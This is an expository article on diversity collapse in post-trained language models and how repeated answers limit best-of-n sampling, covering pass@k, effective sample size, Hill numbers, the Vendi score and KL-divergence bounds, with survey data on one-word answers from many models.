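# Diversity collapse in post-trained language models and the effective sample size of best-of-n sampling

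## Drawing many answers and keeping the best

To get better results from a language model, best-of-n sampling sends it the same prompt n times, ranks the outputs with a scoring procedure, and keeps the top one. This helps only if the outputs differ, since a second answer that merely rewords the first adds nothing to the choice. Current models often repeat themselves, most of all after extensive post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse."

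A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The probability of a finished output y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling More, Getting Less*). A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over whole outputs, in which every essay, program or one-word reply the model could produce has some probability, usually a tiny one.

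Each run with the same prompt and an empty chat history is an independent draw from that distribution. Independent draws can still repeat, just as a die with a four on five of its six faces lands mostly on four. Answers can also repeat without matching word for word. For most purposes, two programs that differ only in their variable names are the same answer. An output type is a class of outputs that count as the same for the purpose at hand, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in the class.

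Training determines how the probability is spread. A base model is a language model after pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a convenient example because its developers released every intermediate version, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter phases followed. The line between base model and assistant is not entirely sharp here, because the developers deliberately mixed some instruction data and worked reasoning into one of those later phases.

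Post-training usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. When a program assigns the reward by checking whether the answer is right, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers can skip stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, six of which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, post-training took about nine of the 56 days of training, which is enough to change the distribution over outputs drastically.

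### Choosing the winner

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, define the method in a line: draw n samples, rank them, return the best one. Whatever does the ranking is the scorer, and it comes in two kinds. A verifier checks correctness. A reward model is a second model that predicts how highly a person or some other judge would rate the output. Sound verifiers exist in only a few domains, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out: a test suite for code, a proof assistant for proofs, an answer key for numerical problems. Even a test suite can pass a wrong program. (Usage varies. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) applies the word "verifier" to reward models, language-model judges and majority votes as well.)

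The standard measure for tasks with a right answer is pass@k, also called coverage, which is the chance that at least one of k draws is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the metric from earlier work and gave it a better estimator. They drew n = 200 outputs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random k of the 200 include a correct one. This is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one draw and 70.2% with a hundred.

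In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. On competitive programming problems, this raised the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 0.02% to 7.1%. They also measured how much of the gain remains without a verifier. On a set of mathematics problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 draws to 98.44% at 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods often failed to pick the correct answers among the draws. More recently, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reported that a perfect chooser would have a 98.9% success rate on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark for agents, though that figure pools attempts from every system on the leaderboard and so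 includes variety that no single model supplies.

An imperfect scorer can do worse than plateau. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a race between the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose a reward model's scores follow a bell curve within each group. Correct answers have the higher mean, and wrong answers have the wider spread. For small n the means dominate and accuracy rises. For large n the spreads dominate, the highest score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer, and accuracy falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover at

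n* = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ].

With a difference of 1 in the means and 0.3 in the standard deviations, that comes to about 260 draws. The formula estimates roughly how many draws it takes for the wrong answers to catch up, and the best number of draws may be different.

### How far n draws reach

Take an output type with probability p. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one hits it with probability

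1 − (1 − p)^n.

Pass@k for a single problem is this formula with p as the chance that one draw is correct. Chen and colleagues show three of their problems, on which Codex had single-draw success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten draws, success is practically certain on the easiest problem, about 84% likely on the middle one and 5% likely on the hardest. The hardest problem takes 139 draws for an even chance of success and 460 for a 90% chance.

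The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Averaging p over a benchmark before using it overestimates coverage, as Bay and Yearick prove. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.2 and never solves another. The average p is 0.1, for which the formula gives 65% coverage at ten draws, but the actual coverage is 45%.

The expected number of hits is np, which is easy to mistake for the probability of at least one hit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That makes one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

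A similar calculation tells how highly the winner ranks. Give each output a quantile, the share of the model's probability that lies on outputs with the same score or a lower one. If scores never tie, the quantile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n misses the top fraction q only if every draw misses it, so it lands there with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n,

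and its expected quantile is n/(n + 1). To see where n/(n + 1) comes from, imagine one extra draw. Each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the best, so the extra one loses to the best of the other n with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is also a ceiling on how often best-of-n can beat a single draw from the same model, with ties counted as half a win.

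For n = 1,000 and q = 0.001, the chance that every draw misses the top 0.1% is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the best draw has about a 63% chance of being in it. The expected quantile of the best draw is 1000/1001, just above 0.999. With 100 draws, the chance of getting at least one in the top 0.1% drops to under 10%, and raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 draws.

These numbers are the same for a strong model and a weak one, because the quantile measures rank within the model's own outputs for that prompt. A thousand draws reach the top 0.1% of those outputs, but if the distribution is narrow, the top 0.1% may be hardly better than the middle.

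Once outputs repeat, the no-ties condition fails too. Beirami and colleagues work through the extreme case of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the good output nearly every time, but its win rate against a single draw never exceeds 75%, because half the time the single draw is the same good output, and a tie counts as half a win. For a model with finitely many outputs, each with a different score, best-of-n returns a given output with probability exactly F^n − G^n, where F is the probability that a single draw scores at most as high as that output and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

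The best answer found then improves in steps as n grows. In another of their examples, the model has five possible outputs. The best has probability one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. After 20 draws, the chance that the second-best output has appeared is above 99%, and further draws add almost nothing until n reaches the thousands.

### Rare answers and high-scoring answers

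"The tail" can mean either the output types that a model rarely produces (the probability tail) or the outputs that the scorer ranks highest (the score tail). Best-of-n searches for outputs in the score tail, and whether these are also in the probability tail depends on the prompt.

Beirami and colleagues find little variation in the output for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A competent model nearly always answers "Paris", which a scorer that checks the facts also rates highest. One draw is therefore enough, and the rare outputs are mostly mistakes. The Codex problem with a success rate of 0.9 is similar. On the problem with a success rate of 0.005, however, the top-scoring outputs are programs that pass, and these are rare.

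Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions, and compared two ways of choosing among them. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which favours more probable outputs, solved 44.5% of the problems. Choosing one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%. So on about a third of the problems, the 100 draws included a correct program, but the one with the highest average log-probability was wrong. A loss of variety could hurt on these problems, though it could also help if the lost variety is mostly error.

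### The same city again

Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world", using the default temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are) and default amount of reasoning. The vast majority of replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", both with and without a user's chat history.

Valparaíso is a perfectly good answer for someone who wants one city, but getting it repeatedly is a problem for someone who wants a thousand. A model that chose evenly among 10,000 cities would name about 950 different ones in 1,000 draws. If a model puts 95% of its probability on Valparaíso, about 950 of the draws would be Valparaíso, and only the other fifty or so could name other cities. If a scorer then ranks the cities by latitude and keeps the northernmost, the n/(n + 1) rule no longer describes the result, since most of the draws tie. How far north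 the winner lies depends on which other cities still have a noticeable probability. If Tromsø in Norway is among them, a few hundred draws may find it. If its probability has fallen to one in a million, a batch of 1,000 draws has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

When a verifier can pick out a rare correct proof or program, finding one is worth thousands of failed attempts. Safety testers want to know how likely a rare dangerous output is, or whether a search over very many plans would turn up an extreme one. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. When the model took its likeliest token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the requests. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*,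 similarly note that a small test can miss a failure that appears in a deployment with billions of queries. Drawing more samples helps testers only a little, because the expected number of hits shrinks in proportion to the probability of the behaviour, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. If a behaviour has probability 0.001, a thousand draws will miss it 37% of the time.

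Post-training moves probability from some types of output to others, so an answer that was rare in the base model can become the usual one. If it instead made every uncommon type rarer, a thousand draws from a repetitive model would be worth only a handful, and sampling could not get far into any tail. The question is whether repeated answers mean that sampling reaches less far into the tails of the base model's distribution or that it reaches different ones.

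## What effective sample size means for repeated draws

Given the model and the prompt, each run is an independent draw, even when a thousand draws produce only a dozen answers in various wordings. Two draws are dependent if the result of one changes the probabilities for the other, but a model that answers "Valparaíso" 95% of the time does so whether or not the previous run gave Valparaíso. The answers repeat because the distribution is concentrated on a few of them. It is therefore usually a mistake to treat the draws as correlated, like survey answers from members of one household, and to look for a correction factor that reduces the thousand to a dozen.

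The first draw doesn't change the model's probabilities, but it does change what an observer who doesn't know them should expect. Someone whose first draw is Valparaíso should expect to see it again, which is why the mistake is easy to make.

A lottery experiment gives an extreme case. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial systems 200 times each for six random numbers between 1 and 49, with a fresh context for every request. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna gave only eight different combinations in 200 answers, one of them 101 times. Almost 14 million combinations are possible, and 200 fair draws would have only about a one-in-700 chance of containing any repeat, so the model was certainly not drawing fairly. But as Żatuchin notes, a biased random process is still random, and the repeats are not evidence that one answer influenced the next.

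Real dependence does occur. If a provider returns a stored answer when the same prompt arrives again, the later outputs depend on the first, and Żatuchin did not rule this out. Dependence can also increase variety. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared independent sampling with asking for n candidates in one pass and with asking for them one at a time, with the earlier candidates in the prompt. Both alternatives to independent sampling gave more diverse answers of comparable quality. Their draws are heavily dependent but repeat less, like cards dealt without replacement.

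### A made-up pair of models

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible output types, and a base model gives each a probability of 0.001. Post-training raises one type's probability to 0.9 and leaves 99 others unchanged. The remaining 900 types share the last 0.001, which gives each a probability of about one in 900,000.

About 900 of every 1,000 draws from the post-trained model are copies of its most common output. The batch's effective sample size depends on what the draws are for, and defensible values range from about one to about two million.

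### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965. Suppose every draw is either correct or not, the overall chance of a correct one is s, and any two draws on the same problem have correlation ρ. The variance of the number correct is then the sum of n variances, each s(1 − s), and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρs(1 − s). That comes to

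ns(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives Kish's effective sample size:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand draws count as about 9.9 independent draws, and a million count as about 10.

Draws that are independent given the prompt can still have ρ above zero when the calculation covers a whole benchmark and the problem is picked at random. In the earlier two-problem benchmark, the model succeeds with probability 0.2 on one problem and 0 on the other, so its average success rate s is 0.1. If we pick one of the two at random and the first answer is correct, the problem must be the solvable one, so the chance that the next answer is correct rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The correlation ρ is the variance of the success rates, 0.01, divided by s(1 − s),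 which is 0.09. This gives ρ = 1/9, so the effective sample size cannot exceed nine.

With enough draws on the chosen problem, the measured success rate settles at either 0.2 or 0, neither of which is the benchmark average. Further draws never make the estimate of that average more precise than one from nine answers, each to a separately chosen problem. But this ceiling of nine does not affect the chance of finding a correct answer, which is 99.9% for thirty draws on the solvable problem.

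Bay and Yearick applied the formula to logs that Brown and colleagues released, which contain 10,000 draws per problem from two Llama-3 models on two mathematics benchmarks. The correlations were between 0.41 and 0.61, so for estimating a benchmark average, the 10,000 draws on a problem carry about as much information as two independent draws. Coverage over the same draws rose to between 98% and 100%.

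Bay and Yearick also checked whether repeated runs on the same problem are correlated. They used a log of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had answered each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark 256 times in each of five sessions. If draws within a session were correlated, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. They found a within-problem correlation of about 0.0007. The total correlation in the log was 0.401, practically all of it due to differences in difficulty between problems. They call this log "dependent-draw", which is an odd name given that they found almost no dependence between draws on the same problem.

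In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times with each of two prompts. The correlations were even higher, from 0.59 to 0.95. On about 80% of the problems, all five runs passed or all five failed. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. The sampling temperature was fairly low, and repetition could narrow the interval more at a higher one.

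The effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. Zhou and colleagues show that a confidence interval computed from a model's 495 pooled runs, as though all were independent, is about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for estimating the model's true success rate on these particular 99 problems, because each repeat counts as a full observation when the problems are fixed.

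The wording in this literature can mislead. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge the same items ten times each. They report that on a balanced set of items, the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Their statistical model gives each item an acceptance rate and treats the judgments as independent given that rate, yet they present the result as a failure of the assumption that repeated samples are roughly independent draws around a stable rate for each item. In practice, a judge that is wrong about an item usually stays wrong, so asking again helps little.

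Errors can also be correlated across different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. Some correlation would arise just because some items are hard for everyone. To measure how much, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree, and the correlation fell to 0.06. The models therefore shared mistakes that human disagreement doesn't predict, although some items could still be hard for models in ways that people don't notice.

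In the example with 1,000 types, the prompt is fixed, so ρ is zero for both models. Kish's formula therefore gives 1,000 draws from either model an effective sample size of 1,000, which doesn't reflect the post-trained model's loss of variety. The value is still correct for estimation. For example, 1,000 draws from either model estimate the probability of one of the 99 unchanged types equally well.

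### Finding a right answer and picking it out

In the MATH-500 log, the draws were so concentrated that 256 of them amounted to about 13 effective answers on the median problem, by a formula explained below. At least one draw was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most frequent answer was correct on only 45%, which was only slightly more than with 64 draws.

Voting stalls because the result converges on the model's most common answer. If the right answer has probability 0.2 and one particular wrong answer has 0.3, each extra draw makes the wrong one more likely to win, even though the right one is almost certain to appear somewhere in the pool. A right answer with the same probability wins if the errors are spread over twenty answers at 0.04 each, even though 80% of the draws are wrong. Bay and Yearick's log has many problems of the second kind. The model was right more than half the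 time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong.

They conclude that the 256 tries "reduce to about thirteen". This is a fair description of the variety, but it doesn't mean that thirteen draws would have found as much. Their model of problem difficulty assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With the log's single-draw accuracy of 0.27 and its correlation of 0.40, the model gives coverage of about 68% after 13 draws and 90% after 256, close to the 88% they measured. By that estimate, the draws after the thirteenth solved about another fifth of the problems. Progress does slow, since under this model halving the share of unsolved problems takes about five and a half times as many draws.

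Bay and Yearick predict that spreading the answers out more, for instance with a higher temperature, would raise the level at which voting stalls, but they leave testing this to others.

### The effective number of types

To describe the concentration itself, one can ask how many equally likely types would be as concentrated as the actual distribution. Two formulas are in common use. One is the inverse sum of squares,

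1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability of type i. Two draws match with probability Σ pᵢ², so this is the average number of pairs one would have to draw before getting a matching pair. The other is the exponential of the Shannon entropy,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A model that chooses evenly among k types has an effective number of k by both formulas, so the base model in the example has 1,000. For the post-trained model, the most likely type contributes 0.81 to the sum of squares and all the others together contribute about 0.0001, which gives an effective number of 1.23. The entropy is 0.79, which gives an effective number of 2.21 by the entropy formula.

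Both formulas belong to a family called the Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill, and Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) works out their properties. The Hill number of order q is

(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

Order 2 is the inverse of the sum of squared probabilities, and the entropy version is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Order 0 counts the types with nonzero probability, and infinite order is 1 divided by the largest probability. Rare types matter less as the order increases. In the example, the post-trained model's score falls from 1,000 at order 0 to 1.11 at infinite order.

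The book's example is the great apes. There are eight species, but 99.99% of individual apes are human, so the Hill number is 8 at order 0 and barely above 1 at almost every other order. Order 0 is the useful one for someone who wants to know whether rare species such as orangutans are present. The order can also change which of two communities counts as more diverse. In data on marine organisms from 16 sites off Norway, the ranking flips with the order for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. Whether one model is more diverse than another can depend on the order in the same way.

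The effective number also depends on what counts as a type. Żatuchin computed it for the individual lottery numbers, where it can range from 6 (the same six every time) to 49, and got 12.4 for gpt-5.6-luna. If whole tickets are the types, the maximum is almost 14 million, but the model's effective number is below 4 because a single ticket made up half its answers.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the claim that models give much the same answers to open-ended prompts, and encounters this problem with metaphors. One pool of responses had an effective number of about 6 when sorted by image, and rivers were the dominant image. But the river metaphors in the two pools studied made 49 and 139 distinct comparisons, with effective numbers of about 15 and 33. Whether two river metaphors count as repeats depends on whether the reader cares about the image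 or the point it makes.

Estimates from small samples come out too low. Applying the inverse-squares formula directly to 1,000 draws from the example's base model would give about 500, because the calculation also matches every draw with itself. Counting only matches between different draws fixes this. The error for the post-trained model is negligible, so an uncorrected comparison would show about half of the true loss. Żatuchin dealt with the problem by simulation, finding that a fair lottery has a median score of 38.5 after 26 tickets, well short of 49. In comparison, 26 real draws of the Polish Lotto scored 41.1.

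### Partial similarity and the Vendi score

Sorting outputs into types forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two of them are the same. The Vendi score avoids this by using degrees of similarity. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it for a sample of n outputs and any similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and meets a technical condition (positive semidefiniteness). Put the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table K and divide each entry by n. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

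exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues.

If two of three outputs are loose paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8 and the third is unrelated to both, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07, and the Vendi score is about 2.35. The score would be 1.89 if the paraphrases counted as identical and 3 if they counted as unrelated. When every pair is either identical or wholly dissimilar, the Vendi score equals the exponential of the entropy over types, so the example's post-trained model still scores 2.21. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, so users can again choose how much weight to give rare outputs.

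The score depends heavily on the similarity function. Suppose a hundred outputs are all equally different from one another, but the function gives every pair a similarity of 0.5, perhaps because they are all English paragraphs on the same subject. The score is then about 19. It can be used to compare two models if the function and the number of outputs are the same, but it doesn't mean that the outputs contain nineteen different ideas. The score also doesn't measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure that does.

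### How many types turn up

An effective number describes the distribution and has no n in it. Someone about to draw a thousand outputs may prefer to know how many different types to expect. Type i turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n, the reach formula from before, and the expected number of distinct types is the sum of these:

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n].

In 1,000 draws, the base model produces about 632 distinct types. The post-trained model produces about 65, made up of the most likely type, 63 of the 99 unchanged types and one of the 900 suppressed types. The base model produces 65 types in about 67 draws. The post-trained model needs about 800,000 draws to produce 632 types.

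For two draws, the expected number of distinct types is 2 − Σ pᵢ², so the inverse sum of squares determines it. With more than two draws, the inverse sum of squares is no longer enough to determine this number. *Entropy and Diversity* gives an exact formula for the expected number of types in n draws, which uses the Hill numbers of every whole order from 1 to n.

Another post-trained model could also give its most likely type 90% of the probability but spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining 999 types. Its inverse sum of squares would also be 1.23.

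| Draws | Base model | Post-trained, 900 types suppressed | Post-trained, remainder even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 95 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 65 | 96 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 633 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 195 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 704 | 1,000 |

The two post-trained models are practically indistinguishable up to a hundred draws, but by 10,000 one has produced almost six times as many types as the other. A small sample in which a model repeats itself is therefore a poor guide to how many types a large sample would contain.

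### Equivalent draws

The number of distinct types is still a total, and it leaves out which types they are. For a search that needs one particular kind of output, the relevant comparison is between the chances of finding that kind with each model. Let p be a type's probability in the base model and q its probability after post-training. Then n draws from the post-trained model miss the type with probability (1 − q)^n, and m draws from the base model miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives

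m = n × ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

The number of equivalent draws is how many base-model draws would have the same chance of producing the type at least once as n draws from the post-trained model. If the type's probability per draw is p in the base model and q in the post-trained model, and both are small, this number is close to n × q/p. It is a simple probability calculation, not a published measure of diversity.

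In the example, 1,000 post-trained draws are worth the following:

- for each of the 99 unchanged types, exactly 1,000 base draws;
- for each of the 900 suppressed types, about 1.1;
- for the favourite, about 2.3 million.

The last figure has little practical meaning, since two draws from the post-trained model already include the favourite 99% of the time. The other two matter more. Each of the 99 unchanged types has the same 63% chance of appearing in the batch as before post-training, even though 900 of the answers are now copies of the favourite. A suppressed type is hardly more likely to appear in the whole batch than in a single draw from the base model.

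In the variant with an even remainder, 1,000 draws are worth about 100 base draws for every type except the favourite. This variant is the only case where it makes sense to say that post-training has shrunk the sample, here by a factor of ten. In the original example, no single factor describes the change, because its size, and sometimes its direction, varies by type.

The number of equivalent draws also depends on how broadly we define a type. If any of the 900 suppressed types would do, we can treat them as a single type whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.001, and 1,000 draws from the post-trained model are then equivalent to less than half a base draw. Those 1,000 draws still have a 63% chance of producing a suppressed type, because a single base draw has a 90% chance.

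The calculation needs p and q, which are hard to estimate for rare types. It also breaks down when either is zero. If q is zero, the effective sample size for that type is zero, and if p is zero, no number of base draws is enough.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) develops a related idea while studying which properties of a pretrained model predict its performance after post-training or with best-of-n. It defines a "coverage profile", which captures whether the model gives enough probability to rare but high-quality responses, and proves that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. Standard measures of average fit can miss poor coverage. In one experiment, the model's overall divergence from the target distribution fell steadily during training while its coverage at times got worse.

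### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Researchers also want to know how strongly best-of-n selects, and for this they commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an output that best-of-n returns, and divide the probability that best-of-n returns it by its probability in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The usual formula for it is

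ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula comes from the quantiles. If scores never tie and no output has appreciable probability by itself, the quantile u of the winner has density nu^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The average of ln(nu^(n−1)) is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n.

The formula does not depend on the model, which is a reason to doubt that it is exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, though several influential papers used it as an exact result. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound again under weaker assumptions and shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs, each with a different score, and the scores vary continuously.

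The formula for the divergence can be far off when a model has few outputs. Suppose a model has four equally likely outputs with different scores. At most, a selection procedure can return the best one every time, which raises its probability from 1/4 to 1, so the divergence can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. Best-of-n nearly reaches this limit after a few dozen draws, but the formula keeps growing and gives 5.9 at a thousand draws.

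More generally, the divergence levels off at ln(1/ε), where ε is the probability of the highest-scoring output. If the favourite in the 1,000-type example also scores highest, the limit is ln(1/0.9), about 0.1. Best-of-n then changes almost nothing, however large n is, because the model already gives that answer nine times out of ten. If one of the suppressed types scores highest, the limit is 13.7, but getting near it takes millions of draws.

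Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) Σ pᵢ², which is 2n(n − 1) divided by the inverse-squares effective number of outputs. The formula is therefore accurate when the effective number is much larger than n², in which case the batch is unlikely to contain any repeats. Otherwise, the bound may be too loose to be useful. For 1,000 draws from the example's base model, assuming all types have different scores, the bound is about 2,000, but the formula gives 5.91 and the true divergence is 5.87.

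A better estimate uses the probability of the output that best-of-n actually returned. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is at most the average of

ln{[1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε},

where ε is now the returned output's probability in a single draw. The numerator is the chance that n draws include this output. If the output is so rare that n draws would probably miss it, the expression is close to ln n. If n draws are almost certain to include it, the expression is close to ln(1/ε), and extra draws no longer raise it. They go on to propose a sharper estimator that corrects for the slack in this bound.

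For long outputs, the formula may be nearly exact but misleading. A batch of 1,000 essays that make the same argument may contain no exact duplicates, and if the scorer gives each a slightly different score, the divergence over complete texts is close to 5.9. Grouping the texts by argument cannot raise the divergence, and here the result is zero, because best-of-n has selected only for wording.

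## How much models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts

Counting repeats requires deciding which answers are the same. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o several times to name one winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics. One reply named Maryam Mirzakhani and another named Terence Tao, but the sentences were otherwise nearly identical. Whether the second reply counts as a repeat depends on whether the definition compares the wording or the person named.

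The two replies differ in wording, but so do two replies that both name Mirzakhani if one uses "has won" and the other "won". Exact matching therefore finds hardly any repeats in texts longer than a few words.

A common alternative is to compare meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The Mirzakhani and Tao replies share a topic, a sentence pattern and most of their words, so their cosine similarity should be very high even though they give different names.

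Zhang and colleagues prefer a definition based on use, which they call functional equivalence. Two outputs are different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Tao is then a new answer for someone compiling a list of medallists, but not for someone who needed a single example. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies printed in the paper, each time in different words. Exact matching would count these as five different answers, even though they give a buyer the same recommendation.

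### One-word answers from 105 models

Exact matching works if the answers are short enough. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. Earlier versions covered 44 models, and the October 2026 version adds recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The matching still required some judgement, since Parikh merged plurals with singulars and "t-rex" with "tyrannosaurus".

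When the answers from all models are pooled, 95% of the trees were oaks and 95% of the tools were hammers. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. For the prompt "Pick a word", which allows any English word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". That share was higher among the 87 models from major laboratories (49%) than among the other 18 (28%), so small or unusual models are not the cause.

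The models were not just giving the most common words. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 different words they picked. The top answer in each category had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% expected if models chose among the answers in proportion to how often people use the words.

The one-word limit doesn't explain the result either. Parikh repeated the prompts without it and took the first answer in each reply, and oak still had a 95% share. The limit did affect names. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common in free replies, presumably because his name takes more than one word.

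These shares combine how often a model repeats itself with how often different models agree. Self-repetition matters more here because best-of-n usually draws from a single model. Parikh also reports the number of different answers per run for each model, which gives the averages below for eight runs.

| Model | Different answers in eight runs | Answers other than the pool's favourite |
|---|---|---|
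| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4 | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.5 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.6 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.6 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.6 | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 5.0 | 73% |

The recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all average fewer than two different answers in eight tries. Meta's Llama 4 Scout repeats itself about as much, but more than half of its answers differ from the pool's most common answer. A model can therefore repeat itself without giving the usual answer. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most models say cheddar.

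Microsoft's Phi-4 is the most varied model in the table, but some of its variety comes from wrong answers. Thirty-two percent of its answers were ones that no other model gave. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that only 15 were valid. One of the invalid answers was "barometer" as a type of weather.

Reasoning before answering seems to make answers more conventional. Of the 25 models in which Parikh could switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning settings than with it off.

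### Compared with people

People also repeat one another. Parikh compared the models' answers with a psychology dataset of the first things people named when given a category, collected around 2004, mostly from American undergraduates. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of people's first answers and 69% of the models' answers. When asked for a tree, 31% of people named oak first. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was "a country", for which 66% of people named the United States first, but the models did so only twice in 820 answers.

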